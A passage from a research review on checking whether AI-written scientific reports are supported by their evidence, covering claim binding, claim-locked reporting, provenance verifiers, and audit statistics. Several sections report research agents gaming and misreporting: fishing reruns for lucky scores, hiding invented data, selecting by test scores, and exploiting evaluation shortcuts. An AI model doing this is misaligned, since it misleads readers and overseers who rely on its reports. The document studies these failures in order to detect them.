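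2. The result says something about s only if f expresses what s means.
3. To check that mechanically, someone must first write down the meaning of s in formal terms, as a second claim g.
4. Code can compare f with g, but whether g expresses what s means is the same problem as in step 2.

Adding more formal claims never removes the need to judge whether each one matches the original sentence. ARATest's agent could write faithful and fully bound declarations for only 54 of 243 claims, and ARATest depends on this judgement for each of them. Lara does not check whether the formula matches the prose.

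The argument is sound, and it rules out a fully mechanical verdict on free prose. It doesn't show that the remaining judgement is unreliable, or that writing f was a waste of effort. Whether f expresses the sentence is a narrower question than whether a folder of results supports it. A reader can see that f includes R and disagree with that choice, whereas the same disagreement would be hard to locate in a language model's verdict of "supported". The practical problem is to make the judgement more reliable, or to recognise when not to rely on it.

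### Making the remaining judgement more reliable

Two people or models could bind the same sentence without seeing each other's work. Code can then compare the two bindings exactly, because each consists of named cells and a relation. If one binder chose only P and the other chose both P and R, the mismatch would show that "strong baselines" needs a definition. If each binder made a mistake 10% of the time, and the mistakes were independent, both would be wrong 1% of the time.

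Mistakes are unlikely to be that independent. Vague wording encourages everyone to take the same shortcut, such as using every baseline in the table, so agreement is useful evidence of a good binding but not proof. Using models with opposite tendencies would help. The results for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggest that such pairs exist, although Sadeghi and colleagues compared verdicts, not bindings. The low agreement on evidence in CLAIM-Bench suggests that double binding would produce many disagreements to resolve.

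Another approach is to translate the formal claim back into prose and compare it with the original sentence. This would expose a binding that had dropped the word "every" or reversed a comparison. It works poorly if the translation makes the claim vague again. A formula that compares M only with P might become "M consistently outperforms the baseline", which looks close to the original even though the formula omits R. The translation would have to name each method and dataset.

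Language models also change how certain a claim sounds when they rewrite it. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models paraphrase 397 scientific findings. Depending on the model, between 37.5% and 64% of the paraphrases expressed a different degree of certainty, according to a language-model judge. Across their rewriting tasks, most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. They didn't test translation from formulas, but a similar tendency in that task would create false mismatches and could hide real ones. If the original sentence overstated a cautious formula, an inflated translation of the formula would appear to match the sentence.

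A person could review the bindings and leave the calculations to software. The reviewer would see the sentence beside the chosen rows, cases and relation, and wouldn't need to open the logs. This might take a minute for the comparison in the example, and the software could reuse the approved binding when the numbers change. But reviewers differ, especially about how strongly a sentence states its claim. When Belem and colleagues asked 129 people which of two texts expressed more certainty, their agreement was only about 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. One reviewer's approval is therefore weaker support for the interpretation of a hedge than for the choice of a table row.

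The checker can also abstain from giving a verdict. Akhter and colleagues found that when a model had low confidence in part of a claim, abstaining harmed the final verdict much less than a confident wrong answer did. But a checker that abstains on every difficult sentence will give verdicts only on the easy ones, which reduces its coverage.

A checker could abstain selectively, though, by trying each plausible binding and giving a verdict only if they all lead to the same one. If M had also beaten R on sketches, the comparison would hold for either choice of baselines and whether "consistently" meant "most" or "every" dataset, so the checker could confirm it. With the actual table, the checker would have to return the comparison to the author to clarify whether R counts as a strong baseline and whether "consistently" allows an exception. It would mark the causal explanation as undecided,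 since no choice of rows could settle it.

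## Writing claims from the record

Linking a finished sentence to its evidence is hard because someone has to work out what the sentence means. A system can avoid much of that work by first deciding from structured results which claims a report may contain, and then having a language model write the text around them. This way, the values and the comparison behind each claim are on record before the sentence is written.

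Early versions of this idea protected only the numbers. *Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (2024) describes data-to-paper, a system that links each number in the text to a table, the table to an output file, and the file to the lines of code that produced it. If the model lacks a value, it must write a placeholder, which makes the software abort the whole run. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025) proposes a similar rule for displayed answers. A number gets a verification mark only if it carries a tag for a recorded claim and matches that claim after permitted rounding. If the record gives economic growth of 5.7%, an untagged "5.7" gets no mark, even though it is correct.

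A sentence can contain a correct number and still claim too much. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) compared the main conclusions of AI-written reports with the documents the reports cited. A language model graded each conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5. On each of four sets of questions, each of the seven systems tested materially overstated at least 22% of its conclusions (a grade of 3 or more). For Google's Gemini Deep Research, the share was 85% to 93%. A system that controls what a model writes therefore needs to limit the strength of the wording as well as the numbers.

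### Claim-locked reporting

In *Provenance Before Prose*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) lock each claim's source, numbers, direction and strongest allowed wording before any prose is written. They call this claim-locked reporting.

The paper's main example uses brain scans of 428 people, 248 with obesity and 180 of normal weight. The analysis divides the brain into 246 regions, which gives 30,135 pairs. For each pair, or "edge", it tests whether the activity of the two regions is linked differently in the two groups. After a correction for the number of tests, 10,041 edges show a significant difference, a third of the total. When the analysis also adjusts for body-mass index (BMI), only 8 remain significant.

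This sharp drop is unsurprising, because the group labels come from BMI (30 or above for obesity, below 25 for normal weight). Once the analysis includes each person's exact BMI, the label adds little information, and any separate effect would be hard to detect. A report that gave only the first count would have the number right, but it would suggest, without support, that obesity has an effect distinct from that of BMI.

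Claim-locked reporting handles the example as follows:

1. The **evidence record** stores the results of the finished analysis, including both counts.
2. The **claim builder** turns the record into a ledger of claims. It creates a claim only if all the required fields point to recorded evidence. Here it creates one claim containing both counts.
3. The **risk auditor** compares each claim with a fixed list of known statistical problems. It attaches a warning that the group label and BMI are circular, but it can't edit the claim.
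4. The **policy controller** sets the limit on language strength. It can lower the limit or exclude the claim, but never raise the limit.
5. The **renderer**, which is ordinary code, prints the numbers and the direction from the ledger. The language model writes only short connecting paragraphs.

The finished ledger entry contains:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | The analyses before and after adjustment |
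| Numbers | 10,041 edges before, 8 after, a fall of 99.9% |
| Direction | Absorbed after BMI adjustment |
| Risk | Group label and covariate are circular |
| Allowed strength | Cautious |
| Forbidden phrases | "independent obesity effect", "obesity-specific mechanism" |

The wording is controlled less strictly than the numbers. Code prints the numbers, but the language model is only instructed to avoid the forbidden phrases, and it could express the same idea in other words. The initial limit on a claim's strength also depends on a label for how well the literature supports the claim, and a language model helped assign that label. Fan and colleagues say that experts should replace or validate this step.

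### Tests on brain scans and clinical trials

Fan and colleagues compared seven ways of writing reports from the same evidence. The closest rival was a hybrid template, in which the language model chooses the value for each slot and code prints it. For the brain-scan reports, they used two groups of participants, two writing models and five runs of each combination, giving 20 reports per method. For clinical trials, they used 200 published results, with two runs per model.

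Their main measure is how far two reports on the same evidence contain the same numbers. If A and B are the sets of numbers in the two reports, reproducibility is

|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Numbers within 5% of each other count as the same. For brain-scan reports, the table also gives the average number of sentences per report that contain a strong term, such as "robust" or "causal", without a hedge. The last column comes from a separate human check of 120 trial reports per method and leaves out reports with no clear direction.

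| Method | Reproducibility, brain scans | Strong sentences, brain scans | Reproducibility, trials | Reversed directions, trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free writing | 32.3% | 2.95 | 74.7% | 14 of 117 |
| Draft, then verify | 15.2% | 2.75 | 74.8% | 11 of 109 |
| Hybrid template | 61.1% | 2.25 | 79.5% | 17 of 119 |
| Claim-locked | 98.5% | 0.75 | 100% | 0 of 116 |

The design of claim-locked reporting nearly guarantees a reproducibility score close to 100%. Comparing it with the hybrid template is more informative because code prints the numbers in both. The gap of 37.4 points on brain scans (95% interval 15.1 to 59.7) therefore comes mainly from fixing the choice of claims in advance. Fan and colleagues also tested the components separately. Reproducibility was 85.0% with a fixed ledger and a language model writing the numbers, and adding the renderer raised it to 98.0%. The risk auditor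 and policy controller barely changed that figure but cut strong sentences from 1.40 to 0.75 per report.

The direction check matters more to a reader than reproducibility, because a reproducible report can repeat the same error every time. But the check favours the locked system, which copies the correct direction from the trial collection into its ledger. The result shows how often other methods fail to preserve a known direction, but not whether a system can work out the direction itself. The test also excluded trials that found no significant difference, a common outcome that research agents have to report.

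Fan and colleagues found no invented results in the claim-locked trial reports when they inspected an automatic check's flags by hand. They did find invented results in 20 reports from the hybrid template and 47 from free writing. The check had flagged 181 of the 800 locked reports for numbers without a match in the evidence, compared with 89 for the hybrid template, so the flag counts alone had made claim-locked reporting seem worse.

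### ScientistOne's writing loop

ScientistOne, the system from Meng and colleagues, gives the language model more freedom. The model proposes the paper's argument itself but has to attach a source to every factual statement. The process has six steps:

1. **Conceive.** A language model reads the research brief, log, scores, code and abstracts, and writes an outline of the argument. Each factual statement has a tag that names its source, such as a log line or a reference.
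2. **Ground.** Fixed code checks that every source exists and that the main score matches the best run. Results for rival methods must come from the research brief or carry the label "estimated".
3. **Critic.** A language model looks for problems the code can't detect, such as contradictions, overclaims and unfair comparisons.
4. **Resolve.** A language model corrects the outline, dropping or softening unsupported statements. Steps 2 to 4 run at most twice, and the system abandons the paper if too few statements have support.
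5. **Compose.** A language model writes the paper section by section and commits each sentence with a number or citation to a source.
6. **Verify.** A claim verifier checks the draft, since composing it can introduce new errors. A language model then rewrites the flagged sentences and removes the tags from the final text.

The verifier has a different rule for each type of claim. It compares numbers with the tagged evidence, uses a language model to check whether a cited abstract supports the sentence that cites it, and checks whether the wording of method descriptions overlaps with the experiment log. It drops claims without a source.

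Meng and colleagues summarise the numerical check as a claim provenance rate, the share of numerical claims that match their tagged log line within 5%. Across ScientistOne's 15 papers, 627 of 639 claims matched (98.1%). Most of the 12 failures were extraction errors, and at most four were real mismatches. In one extraction error, the program treated the "80GB" in a hardware description as an experimental result, and in another it read the subscript k−1 as the number −1.

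### Wrong lines and vague words

A number can match its tagged line and still be wrong. If the electricity paper reports the validation error of 43 as the test error and tags the validation line, the numbers match exactly, and the rule doesn't check what they measure. Tagging the test line wouldn't expose the error either, because 43 is within 5% of the logged test error of 45, as is the incorrect 44.

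The verifier also accepts a match up to three lines from the tagged line, where a log may well contain the same measure for another run. The language model that writes the number also chooses the tag, so if it misreads the log, both can be wrong in the same way. The 98.1% is therefore better evidence that readers have somewhere to look for each number than that the number describes the right experiment. The evidence for the main scores is stronger, because the 75-paper audit reproduced all 12 it could test.

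The verifier passed the phrase "near-optimal" for a different reason. The phrase contains no number to compare, and testing it would require knowing the best possible result or a limit on it. The Ground step counts exaggerated phrases and the Critic checks for overclaims, but neither kept this one out. On one task, an automated reviewer gave three ScientistOne papers overall scores of 1, 3 and 8 out of 10. Meng and colleagues attribute such differences to claims that the verifier doesn't fully cover, including exaggerated wording like this. The verifier also passed the one ScientistOne method description that, according to the audit, did not match the code.

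AutoPaper, a writing system described by Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a New Paradigm of Scientific Discovery with Socialized Artificial Intelligence*, tries to control vague wording by grading the evidence. It labels evidence as unverified, indirect, pilot, protocol-valid (from a run that followed the approved plan), replicated or contradictory. The label then determines what happens to a sentence:

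| Evidence | Treatment of the sentence |
|---|---|
| Replicated or protocol-valid, with a verified source | Accept |
| Indirect or pilot, with a verified source | Weaken the wording or narrow the scope |
| No source, or the source does not support the sentence | Reject |
| Incomplete in a way that further work could repair | Hold back and assign the work |

In the AutoPaper example, a draft sentence claims that a detector for ice-shelf models "demonstrates superior performance". The record contains 36 runs at one setting, and tests of robustness and uncertainty have yet to be done. AutoPaper limits the sentence to that setting and adds that the other analyses are pending. Yao and colleagues present this as an illustration and don't measure whether the rules make papers more reliable. A semantic check is also still needed to judge that "superior" claims more than the runs support.

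### Passing a claim between agents

When several agents share the work, one may rewrite another's claim without knowing that the claim lacked support. Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested whether a record attached to the claim prevents this. They passed each claim through five agents. The claims came from FEVER, a fact-checking collection, and the available Wikipedia evidence neither supported nor contradicted them. Each agent had to write a "concise verified summary" for the next one but received no new evidence to check the claim against.

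In one condition, each agent received only the previous agent's text. In the other, it also received the claim's support status, source, evidence and history, and had to return them with its summary. Some chains used the same model five times, and others used five different models. A model trained to judge entailment then compared the fifth agent's output with the original claim:

| Fifth agent's output | Same model, text only | Same model, with record | Mixed models, text only | Mixed models, with record |
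|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | 62.7% | 97.0% | 31.3% | 95.7% |
| Original meaning plus additions | 14.7% | 0.5% | 28.9% | 0.7% |
| Contradicts the original | 11.4% | 1.6% | 20.7% | 2.1% |
| Meaning partly or wholly lost | 11.3% | 1.0% | 19.1% | 1.5% |

Without the record, fewer than a third of the claims kept their meaning in the mixed chain. The largest drop, from 79.3% to 41.6%, came at the fourth agent, Mistral 7B. The models always ran in the same order, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the model from that of its position.

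The improvement may come mostly from copying. With the record, all the outputs of the first three agents in the mixed chain kept the original meaning, and their measured distance from the original text was 0.000. Copying is the right way to pass on a claim, but research agents also have to combine and shorten claims, which this test didn't require. Cao and Dou also didn't test whether the support status helped or whether a structured format with a separate field for the claim would have been enough. All five models had at most about eight billion parameters, so larger ones might drift less.

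The agents didn't always preserve the record. Mistral returned it complete and correct in only 64.6% of cases. The next agent preserved the record it received in 99.9% of cases, but that record may already have contained errors, so this doesn't show that the original survived the whole chain. It would be safer for software to store the record and let agents read it without rewriting it. The framework doesn't verify or block claims, so an unsupported claim can still reach the final report, though with a label that a reader or another agent can act on.

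### The cost of restricted writing

Claim-locked reporting runs quickly. With DeepSeek as the writing model, a brain-scan report took 77 seconds, compared with 112 for free writing and 295 for drafting and then verifying. Designing the schema takes the most work. Each field of research needs its own claim types, list of valid names, risk tags and audit rules, and the auditor will miss any risk that nobody listed. Findings of no difference need a neutral entry that forbids wording such as "effective". Keeping a history of changes adds more work because reviewers have to deal with superseded entries, a problem *AutoResearch* (2026) acknowledges in its own ledger.

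The schema also doesn't remove the need for binding. Someone still has to decide whether the standard wording for each type of claim matches its fields. They can do this once per type and reuse the result, but a mistake will then recur in every report that uses it. The connecting paragraphs are still ordinary prose, with the usual problems of interpretation.

Restricted wording can be harder to read and to score. One claim-locked report correctly gave a change from 2.77 to 5.76 but did not say in words that the value rose. FActScore, an established measure of factual support, gave it 0. In another trial, it gave a perfect score to a free-form report that reversed the result, because the report's numbers appeared in the source. Claim-locked reporting had the lowest average FActScore of the seven methods, 0.552 compared with 0.835 for free writing. These two cases suggest that flaws in the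 measure partly explain the low average, but a person would probably also prefer a sentence that said the value rose.

The most serious drawback of locking a report is that it excludes interpretations the schema's designers did not anticipate. In the electricity example, a ledger of comparisons could record that temperature data lowered the error in Northby and raised it in Southby, but not the suggestion that Northby's homes use electric heating, which might be the most useful idea in the paper. ScientistOne's model could generate the idea, but the verifier would drop it if it had no source. AutoPaper could hold it back and request a housing survey. A locked report could also print such ideas in a separate section marked as conjecture, so that readers would not mistake them for findings. Full locking suits exploratory work less well than trial summaries and other routine analyses, where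 researchers know the possible findings in advance.

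## Errors that a consistent record can still contain

A structural check finds an error when two records disagree. If the log, the table and the sentence all contain the same error, they agree and the claim passes. An unsupported claim can also pass when every recorded value is correct, if the agent left out the runs that went badly or the experiment could not have answered the question.

### Faulty data and copied mistakes

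Every path in a claim graph ends at raw data, and a traceability check stops there. If the agent in the electricity example had not noticed that the Southby meter was faulty, the program would have done correct arithmetic on wrong readings, and every check would have passed.

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) gave faulty data to two research agents, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist-v2. The agents had to train a classifier to predict whether a hidden rule accepts a sequence of coloured shapes, a task invented so that no language model could have memorised it. Without telling the agents, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so even a perfect classifier would match only 80% or 70% of them. One run of AI Scientist-v2 reported an accuracy of 78.56%. That figure could match the run's log exactly even though a fifth of the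 test labels were wrong.

Because Luo and colleagues knew the highest possible score, they could spot scores that were too high. AI Scientist-v2 exceeded the limit in five of its 20 runs, four times by 20 to 30 points. The researchers found no sign that the system had trained on test data. It had used only part of the supplied dataset or made up a new one, and its papers sometimes failed to say so. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs and did not disclose it either time. One of those two runs scored 66% against a limit of 70%, so the score alone would not have raised suspicion, but the logs showed that the agent had switched to invented data and had given saving time as its reason.

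A mistake in processing can spread just as far as faulty data. Suppose the Northby meter records the energy used in each half hour, but the agent reads each value as average power. A reading of 50 megawatt-hours in half an hour means an average of 100 megawatts, so the agent's demand figures and forecast errors are all half what they should be. The true test error is 90 megawatts, but the log, table, text and a rerun all show 45. All four repeat the same misreading, so together they are no better evidence than the log alone.

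Agents may not correct such mistakes later, because they can be slow to revisit early decisions. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two experiments in which agents spent up to six days on the research questions of unpublished papers. The agents proposed some directions that experts found impressive, then quickly rejected them after tests on low-quality or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious targets within the first day, and neither agent fundamentally changed its approach afterwards. A paper could report all the later work accurately and still depend on a flawed test from the first day.

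### The best of 20 runs

Now suppose the agent adds wind data to its Northby model, but this doesn't change the average test error of 45 megawatts. Individual runs vary with a standard deviation of 1 megawatt because each starts from different random numbers. The agent trains the old model once and gets an error of 45.0 megawatts. It then trains the new model 20 times and reports only the lowest error.

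The expected size of the false gain follows from the normal distribution. Measure each run's improvement on 45 in standard deviations. Let Φ(x) be the probability that one run improves by at most x, and φ(x) the corresponding density. All n runs improve by at most x with probability Φ(x)ⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of the best run, so its expected improvement is

mₙ = ∫ x · n · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ · φ(x) dx

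For 20 runs, m₂₀ is about 1.87, so the expected lowest error is 45 − 1.87 = 43.13 megawatts. The useless data therefore appears to reduce the error by about 4%. Much of this effect comes from the first few reruns. The expected gain is 0.56 standard deviations for the better of two runs, 1.16 for the best of five and 2.51 for the best of 100.

The new model will also appear better about 95% of the time, because all 21 runs are equally likely to have the lowest error and only one of them is the old model's.

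The paper then states: "Adding wind data lowers the test error in Northby from 45.0 to 43.1." The checks give these results:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Links in the claim graph | Both values lead back to logged runs and raw data |
| Text against table | Both values match |
| Comparison rule | 43.1 is lower than 45.0, so the claim holds |
| Source of the number | 43.1 is the test error of a Northby run with wind data |
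| Method against code | The program uses wind data as described |
| Rerun with the same random seed | 43.1 again |

The claim would usually pass the score test that Meng and colleagues used too, since the test's margin here would run from roughly 42 to 48. A rerun can expose a score picked from an ablation experiment because that score belongs to a different program, but the best of 20 runs belongs to exactly the program in the paper. The other 19 runs may even be in the log, but they don't affect the verdict unless someone connects them to the claim, as with an objection that the author leaves out of a Lara program.

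### Selection by research agents

Two agents did something very similar in InnovationEval, a test by the research organisation Epoch AI (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each received 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors to invent a better way of training language models. Their methods were compared with SDPO, a technique from a recent human-written paper that neither model had seen. When the agents struggled to make progress, both reran nearly identical training runs, which gave a useless method more chances of a lucky score. According to the transcripts, both recognised that this would inflate their results. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). In its write-up, it mentioned them only in passing and only for some metrics, while Sol did not mention its reruns at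 all.

Owen and Bye concluded that Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. On a generous assessment, Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. The figure fell to 15% when they counted only the part of the method within the task's scope and allowed for its slower training. They say the write-ups left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known or both, but were not directly untrue. The evaluation covers only one technique, so it can't show how common this behaviour is. But its evidence of selection is unusually direct because the transcripts include the agents' stated reasons.

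An agent can also select results without setting out to, if the part of its software that chooses between experiments has access to the test scores. Luo and colleagues examined this with 20 projects from each system. For each project they took five candidate experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then reversed the test scores and left the rest unchanged. Researchers should use the test set only for the final evaluation, so the reversal should not have affected the choice. Each percentage below comes from 200 choices:

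| Candidate chosen | Original test scores | Reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory: best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory: worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| AI Scientist-v2: best in training and validation | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| AI Scientist-v2: worst in training and validation | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems clearly used the test scores, AI Scientist-v2 more heavily. But a complete reversal is much more extreme than the conflicts in ordinary projects, so the experiment doesn't measure how much this selection inflates a typical result. Both systems are also from 2025 or earlier, and newer agents may choose differently.

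### Tests that measure the wrong thing

Data leakage occurs when a model benefits from information it would not have in real use. The electricity agent might forecast Tuesday's demand using the temperature measured on Tuesday. A real forecast made on Monday would have to rely on predicted temperatures, so its error would probably be higher than 45 megawatts. The paper could describe this design openly, and its text, code and numbers would all agree, so a consistency check would not detect the leakage. An unsuitable metric is just as hard to detect this way. A mean error of 45 megawatts may be acceptable on most days but hide errors of 200 megawatts on the coldest evenings, when the grid has the least spare capacity.

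Luo and colleagues found no evidence that the agents deliberately chose flattering metrics, but some of their choices were arbitrary. The task had two equally valid measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to sequences with many shapes and the other to sequences with many colours. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape measure in all 20 runs where the instructions listed it first, but reported both measures in 17 of the 20 runs where the colour measure came first. It chose its measures while planning and kept to them. AI Scientist-v2 replaced both measures with others in 16 of its 40 runs.

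AI Scientist-v2 showed a clearer bias in choosing datasets. When it was asked to pick four of 20 datasets, 18.0% of its selections came from the easiest of five difficulty levels. That share rose to 47.1% when the instructions also gave the best known score on each dataset. The resulting paper could report every number correctly and still make the method look stronger than it is.

Some agents also exploit the test. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) analyses 252 solutions to AI research and development tasks, taking the best of three attempts for each pairing of model and task. Of these, 16 (6.3%) used shortcuts specific to the evaluation, and GPT-5.5 produced eight of the 16.

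A checker could confirm that a study took all the usual precautions and still accept a benefit that doesn't exist. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) analyse studies that estimate the benefit of a new decision rule from a model of past data, without trying the rule out. The best-looking option tends to owe part of its score to luck, an effect called the winner's curse. The paper shows that this effect can produce large false benefits even if the past decisions were random, the model is accurate and of the right form, and the researchers split the data into separate samples.

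### What logs and code add to the paper

To find out how much an auditor gains from the full record, Luo and colleagues assembled 200 projects for each of four faults, half with the fault and half without. Gemini 2.5 Flash looked for the fault either in the paper alone or in the paper, logs and code together. The last two columns are for the full record:

| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, full record | Faulty projects found | Sound projects flagged |
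|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Misused metric | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection after the results | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so the paper alone was almost useless to this auditor. The logs and code helped a lot, but the auditor still missed a third of the selection cases and flagged 30% of the sound projects.

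The experiment probably overstates the difference for some faults. Leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the agents' own work, so Luo and colleagues inserted examples by hand. For leakage, they changed the code and the logs, so the auditor had little chance of finding the fault in the paper. Their reported p-value also fails the kind of check that statcheck performs. They report p < 10⁻⁷ for all four faults, but on the test they name, comparing 57.5% with 72.5% of 200 projects gives a p-value of about 0.002. The main finding still holds, because the overall difference is far too large to be chance.

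### Run inventories and registered plans

An auditor can detect selection only if the unfavourable runs are on record. A complete run inventory lists every run that started, including crashed and abandoned ones, with its settings, random seed and result. The surrounding software, not the agent, should write this inventory, as with other records. A program could then find all 20 runs with wind data, compare the reported 43.1 with their average of about 45, and flag the claim. The program would need a rule for when two runs count as the same experiment, since an agent could make 20 reruns look like 20 different methods by changing a trivial setting each time.

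Logs already expose many false gains. Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Endedness Bench*, analysed 119 agent runs on language-model training, chip design and a training-speed record. They compared the agents' claimed improvements with the logged results and found that only 16–29% were real. Their method also lists assumptions that an agent builds on without testing. If the electricity agent had written down its assumption that the meter records average power, this list would have directed an auditor to the mistake.

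A plan registered before the runs fixes how many there will be and how the researchers will compare them. The follow-up studies in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) compare systems that select improvements using 16 or 256 test questions, and a dated log contains the plan, which includes four random seeds for each setting. After seeing the results from those seeds, the researchers added four more, and they report the two groups separately. Using 256 questions instead of 16 reduced the overstatement of performance by 13.6 points on one task and 12.5 on the other with the planned seeds, and by 16.2 and 7.5 with the added seeds. Readers can therefore see that the main result doesn't depend on the added seeds.

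Withholding the final test data prevents an agent from choosing among models by their final scores, no matter how many it tries. In *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026), an agent registers the candidate models it tries and submits a single program, which separate software scores on data the agent never had. Someone could still run the whole agent 20 times and publish the best result, so the inventory has to cover those runs as well.

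### New experiments and expert judgement

In the wind example, the average of all 20 runs is enough to correct the claim. When a search tests each of many candidates only a few times, the winner needs fresh runs. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) retested three finalists from each of two search methods with new random seeds. The first method's best search score was 0.707, and all three of its finalists scored lower on the retest, by 0.096 to 0.179, as would happen if they had been selected partly by luck. But all three finalists from the second method, a random search, scored higher, by 0.022 to 0.108, which selection can't explain. The paper suggests that the new seeds may have made a difference, and it notes that its explanation of the lower scores was formed after seeing the results.

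Someone has to compare the Southby meter with a second meter to discover that it is faulty, because no inventory would reveal the fault. Another person could find the half-hour mistake by writing a new program from the meter's documentation, without copying any of forecast.py. Detecting leakage and unsuitable metrics requires someone who knows what information a forecaster has on Monday and which errors matter to the grid. Registering a plan would not fix an unsuitable metric, because the agent would then be committed to using it.

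Experts made this kind of judgement in the six-day experiments, where researchers who had written the original papers reviewed the agents' versions. They rejected both versions, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that one reviewer, David Africa, wrote that the results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices". The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. But the agents' AI reviewing tools had already flagged many of the same problems, and the agents had mainly added caveats to their existing findings in response.

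## Fixed rules compared with language-model auditors

An editor choosing between a rule-based checker and a language-model auditor needs to know how many errors each one finds and how much time its false alarms waste. Both depend on the errors in the test as much as on the tool, so a checker that finds every error its developers planted may still find few of the errors that agents make on their own.

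### Measuring an audit

An audit flags some claims as unsupported and lets the others pass. Six measures describe how well it does this:

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Recall | Unsupported claims flagged ÷ all unsupported claims |
| Precision | Unsupported claims flagged ÷ all flagged claims |
| False-alarm rate | Sound claims flagged ÷ all sound claims |
| Coverage | Claims that receive a verdict ÷ all claims |
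| Repeatability | Claims with the same verdict in every run ÷ all claims |
| Reviewer time | Minutes a person spends for each real error found |

Precision and the false-alarm rate are easy to confuse. If an audit flags ten claims in a paper and five of them are sound, its precision is 50%. If the paper contains 500 sound claims in total, the audit's false-alarm rate is only 1%.

Recall on the claims a checker judges can be high even when its coverage is low. A checker that judges only half the claims might find every error in that half, but its recall for the whole paper would be about 50% if errors are equally common in the other half.

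Fixed rules give the same verdict every time they check the same output, even when that verdict is wrong. Language-model judges can change their verdicts between runs, as they did in the ARATest comparison.

### When errors are rare

Let π be the share of claims that are unsupported, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate. Then

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

For an audit with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, 1,000 claims give these results:

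| | 10% unsupported | 2% unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 100 | 20 |
| Unsupported claims flagged | 90 | 18 |
| Sound claims | 900 | 980 |
| Sound claims flagged | 45 | 49 |
| Precision | 67% | 27% |

The audit performs equally well in both columns, but most of its flags are wrong in the second. If a person needs five minutes to check a flag, each real error takes 7.5 minutes to find in the first case and about 19 in the second. The same audit therefore requires more checking time for each real error as agents become more accurate. To keep its precision at 67% when 2% of claims are unsupported, the audit would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.9%.

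Small tests can't establish a rate that low. Neither the ARATest checker nor the judges raised a false alarm on the 19 valid controls. If the true rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of no false alarms in 19 cases is (1 − p)¹⁹. Setting this to 5% gives the one-sided 95% bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/19) ≈ 0.15

A test with no false alarms could therefore still be consistent with a true false-alarm rate of 15%. At that rate, with 90% recall, only 40% of flags would be correct if 10% of claims were unsupported, and only 11% if 2% were. Lowering the upper bound on the false-alarm rate below 1% would take 299 clean cases with no false alarms. This uncertainty matters more for the language-model judges than for the checker, because anyone can inspect the checker's arithmetic.

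### Planted defects in clinical manuscripts

*Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (Nam, Jeong and Kim, 2026) describes a toolkit that writes clinical papers and stops if a check between stages fails. Its 21 rule-based detectors test, for example, whether patient counts still add up after exclusions.

To test the detectors, Nam and colleagues planted 27 defects, one at a time, mostly in three manuscripts the toolkit had written, and ran the matching detector on each. For comparison, they had a language model from the family that had written the manuscripts look for the same defects with one general prompt.

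| Type of defect | Planted | Found by rules | Found by language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| References | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Numbers and missing analyses | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Scope of the conclusion | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reporting guidelines | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Writing style | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Analysis code | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 27 | 27 | 11 |

More than half the defects concerned style or code. The style defects included an excess of em dashes, which a general reviewer has little reason to report. The code defects were in scripts and two of the reference defects were in the bibliography file, but the language model reviewed only the prose. With these 16 defects excluded, it found nine of the remaining 11.

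The rules' perfect score is also unsurprising, because Nam and colleagues wrote the detectors for types of error they had met repeatedly in earlier projects, then planted examples of such errors. A rule that requires every citation key to have an entry will always find a planted key without one, unless the code has a bug. Nam and colleagues therefore describe the 27 defects as a test suite for known errors, not a representative sample.

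Overall recall is an average weighted by how common each type of error is. If wₜ is the share of errors of type t and rₜ the recall for that type,

r = Σ wₜrₜ

Style and code made up 52% of the planted defects. If they made up 10%, the language model's recall would rise from 41% to 64% with no change in its ability. If half of all errors were of types no detector covers, the rules' recall would fall from 100% to 50%.

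A test with planted errors can't measure precision, because the experimenters decide how common the errors are. The detectors raised no false alarms on the clean versions, but each checked at most a few clean documents. With no false alarms in three documents, the 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate is 63%.

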